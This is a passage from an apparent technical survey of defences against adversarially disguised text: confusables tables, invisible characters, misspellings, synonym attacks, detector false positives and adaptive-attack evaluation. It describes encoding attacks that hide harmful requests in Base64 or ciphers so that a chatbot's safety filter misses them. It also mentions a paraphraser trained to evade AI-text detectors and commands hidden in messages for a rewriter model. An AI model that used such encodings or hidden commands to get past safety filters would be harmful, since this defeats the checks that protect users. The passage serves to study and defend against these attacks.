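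In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma hide a text's most important words and measure how its embedding changes. The method needs a way to rank the words by importance, but no list of synonyms.

*Interpretability and Transparency-Driven Detection and Transformation of Textual Adversarial Examples (IT-DT)* (Sabir, Babar and Abuadbba, 2023) combines detection with repair. It is an early version of the work now called Alert-ME. A trained detector uses word frequencies and two estimates of how much each word influences the prediction. If it flags a text, the system looks for the altered words, tries replacements with similar meanings and checks how the classifier responds. It refers difficult cases to a human analyst.

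In the 2023 version, the researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets with seven attacks. The detector's median F1 score was 92%. After repair, the classifiers' median accuracy on altered texts rose from zero to 93%. The initial accuracy of zero would be expected if the test contained only successful attacks. Because the detector learned from altered examples, it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks than a method that only needs a threshold on the drop in confidence.

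### Counting characters per token

Some detectors of altered text don't need a second version of the text. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) look for prompts that hide a harmful request in a code, such as Base64 or a cipher that shifts every letter. A chatbot can sometimes decode such a prompt even though its safety filter can't.

Their filter divides the number of characters by the number of tokens. The ratio is low for encoded text because tokenisers split it, like disguised words, into short fragments. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When each letter is shifted three places in the alphabet, the passage needs 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best thresholds for four tokenisers were between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token.

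Zychlinski and Kainan applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts. Accuracy was at least 99.1% for every encoding and tokeniser. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts, but fitting a single threshold to so many texts should have little effect on the accuracy. The restriction to English matters more, because ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token. To recognise such scripts, they use GPT-2's older tokeniser, which often splits one character over several tokens. They did not test encoded text in these languages.

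The filter suits texts that are encoded throughout. Suppose a 2,000-character English text has 440 tokens and each look-alike letter adds three. With 15 look-alikes, the average falls only from 4.5 to 4.1 characters per token, and it would take about 80 to bring the average below 2.92. For prompts that are only partly encoded, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the filter to short windows of tokens. The filter still misses synonyms and paraphrases.

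### Tampering, authorship or an unstable prediction

The next table shows the expected results of three of these measures for four texts. The expected drop in confidence is for a normaliser that can reverse the disguise.

| Text | Distance to a canonical form based on character rules | Change when a language model rewrites it | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human letter with French accents | Large | Large | Small |
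| AI-written letter, unaltered | Zero | Small | Small |
| Human-written spam with look-alikes that evade the filter | Large | Large | Large |
| AI-written spam with synonyms that evade the filter | Zero | Probably small | Large |

A text's distance from its canonical form is evidence of unusual characters, which may come from tampering or from ordinary French accents. The amount of rewriting is evidence of whether an AI wrote the text, but an AI-written letter is not necessarily spam. A drop in the classifier's confidence on the altered copy is evidence that its prediction is unstable. This last measure has the advantage that accents barely affect it, because removing them should hardly change a spam filter's answer.

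A defender who uses a language model as the normaliser mixes the first two kinds of evidence. If someone disguises an AI-written text with look-alike characters, the model restores the Latin letters, and each restored letter counts as an edit, which lowers the score towards the human range. In tests by Li, Hao and colleagues, AI-written texts averaged 0.861 and human ones 0.698. If the model restored every look-alike and otherwise edited as before, disguising about a fifth of the characters would close that gap. The defender can avoid this by first restoring the letters with a confusables table and recording how many changed, then measuring how much the language model rewrites.

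## Innocent texts that get flagged

Innocent texts get flagged for three reasons. First, the normaliser can damage clean text, so the classifier receives something the author didn't write. Second, a classifier that takes raw text as input can treat unusual characters as signs of spam or machine authorship. Third, a distance feature can treat every alteration as suspicious, whatever caused it. Normalisation fixes the second problem but causes the first, so a defender has to find out which problem the system has before choosing a remedy.

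### Clean text that the normaliser changes

Shill and Nandi applied their 47-entry confusables table and Unicode's full list to 2,160 unaltered documents from each of their two benchmarks and counted how many documents changed. They also counted how many of their nine detectors flagged more unaltered human texts from RAID after normalisation.

| Confusables table | RAID documents changed | DetectRL documents changed | Detectors with more false positives |
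|---|---|---|---|
| 47 entries | 60 (2.8%) | 17 (0.8%) | 0 of 9 |
| Unicode's full list | 330 (15.3%) | 44 (2.0%) | 4 of 9 |

The four detectors were Binoculars, the RoBERTa classifier and two versions of Fast-DetectGPT. The full list probably harmed only Binoculars and the two versions of Fast-DetectGPT. RoBERTa probably got worse because that setting also collapsed whitespace, since it got worse with the small table too once whitespace collapse was on. The paper doesn't give the size of the increases.

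The full list does more damage because Unicode compiled it to detect confusable strings, as explained in *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023), the standard that defines it. If someone registers the username "аdmin" with a Cyrillic "а", a program converts both that name and the existing "admin" to a form called a skeleton and compares the two. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, quotes the standard's warning that skeletons are "not suitable for display to users" and should not be used to normalise identifiers. The documentation for MetaCPAN's *Unicode::Security*, a software library for these checks, likens a skeleton to a hash code, which a program uses for comparison and then discards.

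Merging as many similar characters as possible helps when comparing names. The list maps the capital "I", the digit "1" and the vertical bar to a lowercase "l", and the digit "0" to a capital "O". A classifier then receives "lllinois" instead of "Illinois" and "2Ol9" instead of "2019". Nearly every English document contains a capital "I", so a change rate of only 15% implies that Shill and Nandi applied the list only to characters other than ordinary letters and digits. Those characters still include a lot of ordinary typography. For example, the list turns a curly apostrophe into a straight one, an en dash into a hyphen and the multiplication sign into the letter "x".

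Such small repairs could make a human text look more machine-written, since plain punctuation may be more predictable to a language model. The detectors' thresholds also came from uncleaned texts. A defender who cleans every incoming text can instead set the threshold on cleaned innocent texts, which brings the false-positive rate back to its target but may lower the detection rate.

The small table has collisions too. It maps the Greek "ρ" to "p", so "ρ = 0.5, p = 0.01" in a scientific abstract becomes "p = 0.5, p = 0.01". It does more harm in Russian text because it covers only some of the letters. "Москва" (Moscow) becomes "Mocквa", with four Latin letters and two Cyrillic ones, which is the kind of mixed word the normaliser is meant to remove.

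NFKC also alters innocent text. It turns "10⁵" into "105" and "™" into "TM". Di Cristofaro notes that specialists call this form "destructive" because nobody can recover the original from the output. He uses it anyway, but keeps the original spelling as an annotation beside the normalised word. He also replaces emojis with their official names beforehand, because NFKC would otherwise change 31 of them. A moderation system can easily keep the original spelling too, so that a person who reviews a flagged message sees what its author wrote.

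### Two-sided evaluation

Researchers usually test a detector by disguising machine-written texts and comparing their scores with those of unaltered human texts. This can't show what happens to a person whose own text contains the same characters. A two-sided evaluation makes the same changes to both groups. Let S be the detector's score, H and M the unaltered human and machine-written texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after attack a. Shill and Nandi compare two versions of the AUROC:

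$$\text{AUROC}_1(a)=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_2(a)=\text{AUROC}\big(S(H_a),\,S(M_a)\big)$$

The one-sided version ranks altered machine-written texts against unaltered human texts, and the two-sided version ranks them against altered human texts. The invented scores below show how much their results can differ.

| | Human texts | Machine-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 |
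| With invisible characters | 8, 9, 11 | 7, 10, 12 |

Without an attack, the machine-written text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. After the attack, the one-sided AUROC rises to 1, because every altered machine-written text scores above every unaltered human one. This rise is misleading, because the two-sided AUROC, for which the human texts are altered too, is 5/9, or 0.56, which is close to guessing. A threshold of 4.5, which flagged none of the human texts before the attack, flags all of them after it.

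Shill and Nandi found this pattern when they inserted zero-width characters into RAID documents. The table shows six of the nine detectors, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of unaltered human texts.

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, one-sided | AUROC, two-sided | Altered machine texts flagged | Altered human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
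| Log-rank | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 22% | 10% |
| RADAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 0% |

The log-probability detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts here and all 1,440 on DetectRL. RADAR fails in the opposite direction, flagging none of the altered machine-written texts. Its one-sided AUROC rises to 0.96 because these texts score above most human texts, but they still fall below the threshold.

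A likely reason for the high scores is repetition. RAID's attack fills the text with zero-width characters, and a language model soon assigns a high probability to each new one, which raises the text's average probability. A more capable model can make the problem worse. With GPT-Neo as its language model, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts. With a pair of larger Falcon models, it was slightly better at telling unaltered human and machine texts apart, but it flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts.

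Lastde flagged 71% of human texts that contained look-alike characters and Fast-DetectGPT with the smallest GPT-2 flagged 70%, while the log-probability detector and Binoculars flagged almost none. Across both benchmarks, the attack raised one-sided AUROC in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and attack. Under two-sided scoring, none of the 162 improved significantly and 93 got significantly worse.

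DetectRL had also attacked human texts, but it compared them with unaltered machine-written texts and chose a new threshold for each attack. Because the threshold changed, its results can't show how many more human texts the original one would have flagged.

Cleaning the text removes almost all of the misreading and, as in the tests described earlier, returns the log-probability detector's false-positive rate to about 1%. This protects innocent writers, including those who don't know their text contains anything unusual.

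The 98% applies only to heavily altered texts. Someone who copies a paragraph from a website may pick up one or two zero-width spaces, and Shill and Nandi didn't test such light contamination. Few innocent texts are as full of invisible characters as RAID's attacked ones. If 1% of innocent texts were, the overall false-positive rate would be

$$0.99\times 1\%+0.01\times 98\%\approx 2\%$$

The average would only double, but half of all the people wrongly flagged would come from that 1% of writers.

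Cleaning doesn't help when a tool has changed the words. After an automatic paraphrase, Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20% of human documents and Binoculars flagged 14%. RADAR flagged 37% of human texts that a program had translated into another language and back. On these translations, RADAR's one-sided AUROC rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while its two-sided AUROC was 0.55. Whether these flags are false positives depends on the rule the detector is used to enforce, because a paraphrased essay contains machine-chosen words even if its author only wanted better grammar.

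### Ordinary reasons for a distance

A classifier that receives the distance as a feature can learn to treat any alteration as suspicious, especially if its training data contain disguised target texts but no disguised innocent ones, as may have happened with PIFE. Such a classifier may flag innocent texts, because many people write texts with a positive distance every day.

Accented names are the simplest case. Di Cristofaro collected 6,163 Instagram posts that 13 fashion brands published in 2022. The name "Chloé" appears 267 times, and in 11 of those occurrences the accent is a separate character. A normaliser that only joins accents to letters changes those 11, while one that strips accents changes all 267.

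The posts also contain 899 characters that NFKC replaces, such as decorative letters. One brand, Forever21, accounts for 765 of them in 948 posts. The other 12 brands average about one per 39 posts. A distance feature would therefore single out Forever21 for using decorative letters.

Emojis that contain zero-width joiners also have a positive distance if the normaliser deletes the joiners. Di Cristofaro found that SketchEngine, a widely used text-analysis tool, split the transgender flag into a white flag and a separate symbol. In a hate-speech classifier, such a split loses meaning and also falsely suggests tampering.

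Some languages need invisible characters. In the Persian verb "mi-khāham" ("I want"), a zero-width non-joiner stops the prefix from connecting to the next letter. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a zero-width joiner to form its first syllable correctly. Khmer has no visible spaces between words, and writers can mark the breaks with zero-width spaces. The Unicode Consortium therefore allows joining characters in usernames and other identifiers in limited contexts.

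*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common invisible characters are as part of a study of watermarks, which are hidden marks made of look-alikes and invisible characters that show where a text came from. It used the same 1,012 human-translated sentences in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. In 22 of the 40 varieties, the text already contained some of the four invisible characters that such a watermark might insert. The Persian sentences had 1,739 non-joiners, or about 1.7 per sentence, so a rule that flags every text with an invisible character would flag almost any Persian paragraph.

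Many texts mix scripts for good reasons. A chemist writes "β-carotene" with a Greek letter, and a Chinese reviewer writes "iPhone" in Latin letters. Chinese is written without spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces treats the whole clause around "iPhone" as one mixed-script word. Unicode's mixed-script check has a level that permits Latin letters next to Chinese, Japanese or Korean ones, and a stricter level that doesn't. NFKC can itself create a mixture by replacing the micro sign in "5 µm" with the Greek letter mu, which then stands next to a Latin "m".

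Software adds characters that nobody typed. Text copied from a PDF can contain soft hyphens at old line breaks and joined letters such as "ﬁ". According to Nemecek and colleagues, the education company Rumi reported in April 2025 that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, left narrow no-break spaces in long answers. The spaces survived pasting into Google Docs, and people took them for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Such a space might be useful evidence for a detector of AI-written text, but it is poor evidence of an attempt to disguise text. French typography also uses the character before some punctuation marks.

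Dialect text can be flagged when the normaliser corrects words. Character rules leave the Scots "dinnae" ("don't") unchanged, but a spelling model trained on standard English may replace it. A message written entirely in dialect could then be further from its normalised form than spam with two disguised letters, and the corrections might also change its meaning.

### One million messages

Suppose a platform receives a million messages, of which 1,000 contain look-alikes meant to fool its filter, and flags every message that the confusables table changes. Assume that it catches all 1,000. If t is the share of disguised messages that it flags, f the share of innocent ones and p the share of all messages that are disguised, then the share of correct flags is

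$$\frac{t\,p}{t\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

With the small table, f, the share of innocent texts flagged, is about 3% on RAID. The platform flags 29,970 of the 999,000 innocent messages along with the 1,000 disguised ones, so only 3.2% of its flags are correct. With Unicode's full list, f is about 15%, so the platform flags 149,850 innocent messages and only 0.7% of its flags are correct. The next table repeats the calculation with the rates from DetectRL and for a platform where one message in ten is disguised.

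| Table and source of the innocent rate | Innocent texts changed | Correct flags, 1 in 1,000 disguised | Correct flags, 1 in 10 disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 entries, DetectRL | 0.8% | 11.1% | 93% |
| Full list, DetectRL | 2.0% | 4.8% | 85% |
| 47 entries, RAID | 3% | 3.2% | 79% |
| Full list, RAID | 15% | 0.7% | 43% |

The same rule can be nearly useless on one platform and quite good on another, because its value depends mostly on how common disguised messages are. If one message in 1,000 is disguised, at least half the flags would be correct only if the table changed no more than about one innocent message in 1,000, and all the measured rates are far higher than that.

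Real rates could be higher or lower. Both benchmarks contain only English, and these counts leave out changes made by other rules, such as NFKC and the deletion of invisible characters, so a platform with Persian or French users would flag more innocent messages. But a chat message is shorter than a news article, so it is less likely to contain an unusual character. It is also generous to assume that the table catches every disguise, particularly for the small table, which missed over a third of the substitutions in DetectRL.

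### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to set separate thresholds for different kinds of text. Creanga and Dinu recommend setting them by domain, after their detector flagged most human scientific abstracts. In a plot of the detector's internal representations, formal human texts lie among the machine-written ones, while casual Reddit posts lie apart. A stricter threshold for abstracts flags fewer human ones, but where the detector can barely tell human from machine-written abstracts, it also misses most of the machine-written ones.

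Text length can also affect false positives. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of human texts of that length. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false-positive rate at 1% on short texts, but its detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. Binoculars' performance was stable at every length.

Each additional threshold needs its own sample of innocent texts. With 1,000 texts per group, a 1% threshold depends on the ten highest scores, which is about the least a defender should accept. Forty languages and three length ranges would require 120,000 known innocent texts, which may be hard to find for a language such as Khmer. Grouping texts by language also misses differences within a language. Shill and Nandi cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which detectors wrongly flagged over 60% of English essays by non-native writers.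 If a defender set one threshold for all English texts, the average rate of false flags would hide the higher rate for that group.

A distance threshold high enough to pass ordinary Persian text also passes Persian spam with a similar number of zero-width characters inside its words. Rules that depend on the script are more precise. Nemecek and colleagues use one in their watermark, which never inserts joiners or non-joiners into Arabic script or into Indic and similar scripts where they change how letters combine. A normaliser could likewise keep those two characters in these scripts and delete only zero-width spaces and word joiners. In their data, this rule leaves all 1,739 Persian non-joiners in place. It doesn't solve the problem for Khmer, where the zero-width space is part of normal writing.

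Shill and Nandi advise matching the look-alike table to the attacks the defender expects. A small table damages less clean text but leaves more of an unexpected attack in place. A defender can reduce the damage further by applying the table only to words that mix scripts, which would leave "Москва" intact. In the English sentences of Nemecek and colleagues, Unicode's mixed-script check flagged no words before watermarking and 94.7% after the researchers replaced every character they could. However, an English word spelled entirely with Cyrillic look-alikes doesn't count as mixed, so the defender would not apply the table to it.

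Distance is most useful when combined with other evidence. On RAID, when the small table changes a message, the odds that it is disguised rise by a factor of 1/0.03, or about 33. Starting odds of 1 to 999 rise only to 33 to 999, which is the 3.2% from the example above. But if the normalised text contains a request for a password, and its wording alone gives odds of 1 to 10, the change raises them to 33 to 10, a probability of 77%. With the full list, the factor is only about 7 and the probability 40%.

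Multiplying the odds this way assumes that innocent messages with suspicious wording are no more likely than others to contain unusual characters. The assumption can fail for some groups. For example, a Russian bank's English-language security notices may both mention passwords and contain Cyrillic names, so the calculation would count two harmless features of the same sender's messages as independent evidence against it. A defender can correct for this by measuring how often the table changes innocent messages that the classifier already scores as doubtful, and using that rate instead of the 3% for all messages.

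## How attackers adapt

An adaptive attacker chooses changes to the text with the defence in mind, whether they have read the normaliser's code or only noticed that an old trick no longer works. The table lists five ways to adapt and the evidence that each one works against text classifiers.

| What the attacker does | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Uses changes that no rule covers | Demonstrated by people and by search programs |
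| Changes the wording, which character rules can't restore | Demonstrated, mostly with attacks that ignore the defence |
| Keeps the changes below a distance threshold | Demonstrated on images, only argued for text |
| Exploits the mistakes of a learned normaliser | Demonstrated for spelling correctors, only argued for rewriters |
| Alters an innocent person's text so that a detector flags it | Effect on detectors measured, malicious use only argued |

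### The red-team test of Meta's normaliser

Bitton and colleagues asked members of a cybersecurity red team, who attack systems to test them, to disguise hate speech. In the first half of the session, the participants used tricks they had seen online. In the second half, they could read the normaliser's code and had to get past it. The researchers ran the resulting 98 texts through five hate-speech models, and the normaliser raised the average score from 39.52% to 41.32%.

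These scores look like detection rates, but they probably aren't. All ten match a macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of a model's F1 scores for hateful and for harmless texts. Since the test contains no harmless texts, the second F1 is zero, and a model that catches k of the 98 texts scores

$$\frac{k}{98+k}$$

A perfect model would therefore score only 50%. The last two columns of the table show how many texts each model caught, calculated with this formula.

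| Model | Score before, % | Score after, % | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 32.41 | 35.95 | 47 | 55 |
| Round 2 | 40.61 | 41.32 | 67 | 69 |
| Round 3 | 39.88 | 41.32 | 65 | 69 |
| Round 4 | 42.01 | 43.68 | 71 | 76 |
| All rounds | 42.69 | 44.32 | 73 | 78 |

The normaliser helped the models catch about five more texts out of 98. On computer-generated disguises, it had raised the same five models' scores by an average of 28 points for zero-width characters and 24 for fancy fonts.

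Bitton and colleagues attribute the difference to the tricks participants chose. Many of the 98 texts contained typos or used digits and symbols in place of letters, and the rules repair neither. On computer-generated versions of these two disguises, the normaliser's average gains were 0.0 and 0.3 points. Participants also stretched words, as in "hellllooooo", and replaced whole words with emojis. There was also less damage to repair, because the models caught about two thirds of the disguised texts without the normaliser.

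The researchers conclude that the normaliser helps enough even against adaptive attackers, but five texts in 98 is weak support. They don't report the two halves of the session separately, so the effect of reading the code is unknown. They also don't give scores for undisguised versions of the texts, which would show how much damage remained after normalisation.

A confusables table has the same weakness as these rules. Shill and Nandi's small table missed over a third of the look-alikes in DetectRL, although nobody had designed that attack to avoid it. An attacker who had read the table could restrict the attack to look-alikes missing from it.

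### Misspellings that people write

Early attack programs generated misspellings by fixed rules, which a defender could copy and reverse. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected misspellings that people had actually written. Their program, ANTHRO, searched more than 18 million texts for words that sound alike but differ in spelling, such as "republican" and "republikan", and found over 600,000 variants. It attacks a classifier by replacing the most influential words in a text with the variants that lower the classifier's score most.

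The researchers tested ANTHRO and three older attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. They then added three normalisers. One strips accents, one replaces look-alike characters, and one corrects spelling with a neural model called NeuSpell. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Kind of change | No normaliser | Three normalisers |
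|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | Accented letters | 54 | 11 |
| DeepWordBug | Look-alikes | 51 | 2 |
| TextBugger | Artificial typos | 81 | 66 |
| ANTHRO | Misspellings from real texts | 80 | 74 |

The normalisers nearly eliminate look-alikes and accents but barely affect real misspellings. NeuSpell was trained on common misspellings and random changes to letters, so it handles artificial typos better than deliberate respellings. The attacker also needs to find only one variant that NeuSpell leaves unchanged. When the attack could use either ANTHRO's or TextBugger's variants, it succeeded 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa with all three normalisers in place.

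Le and colleagues also tested Perspective, Google's commercial toxicity detector. Replacing half the words in toxic comments with randomly chosen variants lowered its precision from 0.95 to 0.82. The combined attack, which selects the most damaging changes, lowered it to 0.12. A test with random misspellings would therefore have made Perspective look far more robust than it was.

Ye, Le and Lee (2023) built the *NoisyHate* test set from the same kind of misspellings. They altered one important word in each toxic comment and asked crowd workers whether the result looked like something a person would write, which left 1,339 comments. The next table shows how often four spelling correctors restored the original, in percent.

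| Misspelling | Example | Google | Bing | pyspellchecker | NeuSpell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | stuppppid | 69.8 | 40.6 | 54.4 | 29.4 |
| Missing letters | stupd | 75.1 | 53.3 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| Digits or symbols | 5tupid | 32.2 | 42.6 | 80.9 | 44.8 |
| Mixed capitals | sTuPId | 93.4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 86.7 |
| Capitals that spell a second word | democRATs | 95.4 | 96.3 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
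| All | | 75.5 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 58.3 |

The overall figures overstate how well the correctors worked, because the comparison ignored capitalisation and therefore counted most words with odd capitals as restored. No corrector was reliable on all three of the other kinds of perturbation. Pyspellchecker, a simple word-frequency tool, did best on digits and symbols, while Google's corrector did best on repeated and missing letters.

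Altering one word per comment lowered Perspective's detection rate from 81.4% to 67.2% at a threshold of 0.5. BERT detected only 55.7% of the altered comments.

### Changes of wording

When an attacker swaps words for synonyms and leaves the characters alone, the cleaning rules have nothing to repair. In Shill and Nandi's test of RAID's synonym attack, Binoculars' true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) fell from 74% to 30%. The table compares the TPR of six detectors at 1% FPR, in percent, on this attack and on DetectRL's word-level attack.

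| Detector | RAID: AUROC change | RAID: unaltered | RAID: synonyms | DetectRL: unaltered | DetectRL: word attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | −0.181 | 74 | 30 | 73 | 21 |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | −0.245 | 69 | 22 | 65 | 8 |
| Lastde | −0.290 | 41 | 9 | 56 | 0 |
| Log-probability | −0.238 | 21 | 9 | 42 | 0 |
| RADAR | −0.008 | 24 | 16 | 41 | 28 |
| RoBERTa | −0.028 | 23 | 17 | 17 | 2 |

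The first four detectors rely on token probabilities, so replacing likely words with less likely synonyms removes the evidence they use. Human texts already contain more unlikely words, so their scores fall less. Shill and Nandi describe the drop as roughly twice as large for machine-written texts, but in their figures the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 2.5 across the seven probability-based detectors.

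The attack barely changed the AUROC of the two trained classifiers, RADAR and RoBERTa, on RAID. Shill and Nandi attribute this to the classifiers responding to word choice and style, which a synonym leaves intact. However, both classifiers lost between a quarter and a third of their detections at the strict threshold. On DetectRL, RoBERTa's detection rate fell from 17% to 2%, so training on labelled examples does not always protect a detector. Even on RAID, Binoculars caught more machine-written texts under attack than either classifier caught without an attack.

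The synonym attack made the same kind of substitution regardless of the detector, so an attacker who consults the detector could probably evade it more often. Shill and Nandi cite work by Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), who used reinforcement learning to train a paraphraser to escape detection. The paraphraser reduced the average TPR at 1% FPR to 0.001. An ordinary paraphraser lowered Binoculars' score by only six points.

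### Staying below a distance threshold

Suppose a system flags any text whose distance from its canonical form exceeds a limit τ. An attacker then needs a text x that satisfies two conditions:

$$f(x)=\text{innocent}\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,N(x))\le\tau$$

Changes of wording can meet the second condition without adding to the distance, because character rules don't affect them. Look-alikes do add to the distance, but the limit has to be high enough to allow accents and curly quotation marks. A 1% limit allows 20 swapped letters in a 2,000-character text, and about 15 were enough for some texts to evade the detector in Creanga and Dinu's experiment. Look-alikes in the table help the attacker only if the classifier receives the raw characters.

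This argument has been tested directly only on images, not on text. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing, a detector that compares a classifier's predictions on an image and its simplified copies. They first looked for altered images that still fooled the classifier after simplification, and found one for every handwritten digit in their sample, even when the simplified copy had only black and white pixels. The attack needed larger changes than before, 3.86 instead of 1.38 on their scale, but people could still recognise the digits. Smoothing the image instead did not increase the change needed.

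He et al. crafted images so that the model's predictions on each image and its simplified copies agreed, which kept the difference below the detector's threshold. Combining both simplifications was not a much stronger defence than reducing the colours alone. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the same detector by running known attacks at higher strength, with little visible distortion.

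*Feature Squeezing* objects that the attacker in He and colleagues' study could change any pixel by any amount, so a high success rate is weak evidence about robustness. It also notes that the attack took about 20 seconds per digit, 60 times as long as the ordinary version. As a countermeasure, it suggests simplifying images in a random way that the attacker can't predict.

Later evidence suggests that randomness alone is not enough. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for images on web-shop pages, including one that added random noise. With that defence, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who didn't know about the noise and 12.1% against one who did. The informed attacker tried each change under two random draws of noise and optimised for both. With JPEG compression, which is not random, accuracy also fell, from 40.0% to 8.3%.

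### Exploiting a learned normaliser

An attacker can exploit a spelling corrector's mistakes as well as the classifier's. The corrector built by Pruthi and colleagues did well against one or two edits per text, but much worse when Jones and colleagues searched for damaging typos in every word. Each additional typo gives the corrector another chance to choose the wrong word.

Comparable attacks on rewriters based on language models are still theoretical. A spammer could hide a command in the message, or look for wording that the rewriter reliably changes into something harmless.

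Defences that remove noise from a classifier's internal representation also need stronger tests. Diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, could produce suitable attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey that catalogues 50 papers, lists only one such attack on ordinary text classifiers and describes this line of research as almost undeveloped. The public abstract of the paper on that attack gives no success rate.

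### Getting an innocent person flagged

An attacker may want a detector to flag someone else's text, such as a rival's job application. In Shill and Nandi's two-sided tests, invisible characters made one detector flag 98% of human-written documents in RAID, which suggests that this could work. However, they altered the documents to measure errors, and they report no case of anyone using the method against a real person.

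Cleaning removes the inserted characters, although a system that also treats the distance between the raw and cleaned text as evidence may still penalise the victim for them. Cleaning can't undo changes to the wording. In DetectRL, Binoculars flagged 14% of human documents polished by a language model, compared with 1% of the originals. But a victim who rereads the text might notice new wording, and almost certainly won't notice an invisible character.

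### How defenders respond

The simplest way for a defender to respond is to add a rule for each new trick. Ye and colleagues repeated four published attacks on Perspective in 2022, after Google had updated it. Writing "moron" as "mo.ron" had lowered a comment's toxicity score from 0.80 to 0.13, but the updated system scored the altered comment at 0.86. A misspelt swear word still lowered another comment's score to 0.55. Four examples are too few to show how general the improvement was. An update also only helps once the defender has noticed the trick.

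Adversarial training can cover changes that are hard to write rules for. Le and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on misspellings from 34 million news comments, which were separate from the texts that ANTHRO had searched. They also built a classifier that receives a code for each word's sound instead of its spelling. The table shows the percentage of attacks on toxic comments that succeeded.

| Defence | ANTHRO | ANTHRO and TextBugger combined |
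|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 72 | 82 |
| BERT with three normalisers | 65 | 85 |
| BERT trained on misspellings | 41 | 72 |
| Classifier based on sound | 14 | 86 |

The sound code is itself a canonical form, since "republican" and "republikan" share one code. It works well against misspellings that keep the sound, but an attacker using the combined attack can switch to typos that change it. Merging by sound can also conflate different words. Ye and colleagues point out that ANTHRO's method treats "maim" and "mam" as variants of each other.

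More training examples don't always help against changes of wording. *DeBERTa-ConPara* generated paraphrases of its training texts, kept those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 to the source, and trained the detector to represent both versions alike. This did not improve the detector's best configuration, possibly because the RAID texts in the training data already included paraphrases.

Bitton and colleagues recommend combining rules for character changes with retraining for changes of meaning. But in experiments by He and colleagues, combining several weak detectors gave little more protection than using the strongest one alone. Exact character rules are a better component than a weak detector because their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every rule. The attacker can still make other kinds of change, which the retrained model has to handle.

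### What a fair test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete. The attacker uses full knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. If the defender then changes the defence, the old result no longer counts and a new attack is needed.

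The same work recommends scoring the best attack for each input. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the system classifies text x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The tester should report

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a} f(a(x))\quad\text{instead of}\quad \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x))$$

Suppose typos fool a filter on two of four spam messages, and synonyms fool it on the other two. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but a spammer who uses whichever attack works on each message gets all four through.

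Even this score depends on which attacks the tester thought of. Jones and colleagues therefore distinguish accuracy against a particular attack from robust accuracy, the share of texts that a system classifies correctly under every permitted change. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and any one attack gives an upper bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}$$

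Upper bounds on a defence's robustness can be far too optimistic. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that most papers proposing a defence are soon refuted by other researchers, largely because security evaluations are hard. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports breaking thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that evaluators have to design each test for the particular defence.

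*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that automates part of the work of adapting attacks to a defence by assembling them from reusable parts. Against 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful attacks than a standard collection of attacks did, and against the other 14 it did about as well or better.

Much of this literature concerns images. With text, a tester also has to confirm that readers still understand the altered message, since an attack that turns spam into nonsense does not help the spammer. In a study by Ye and colleagues, crowd workers rejected about a fifth of the altered comments they judged, even though the misspellings came from real posts.

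The table applies these standards to the main results for text.

| Test | What the attacker could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bitton and colleagues, red team | Read the code in half of the session | About 5 more of 98 texts caught |
| Le and colleagues, three normalisers | Search for misspellings that get through | 74% of ANTHRO attacks succeeded |
| Jones and colleagues, spelling corrector | Search for damaging typos in every word | 35.3% accuracy |
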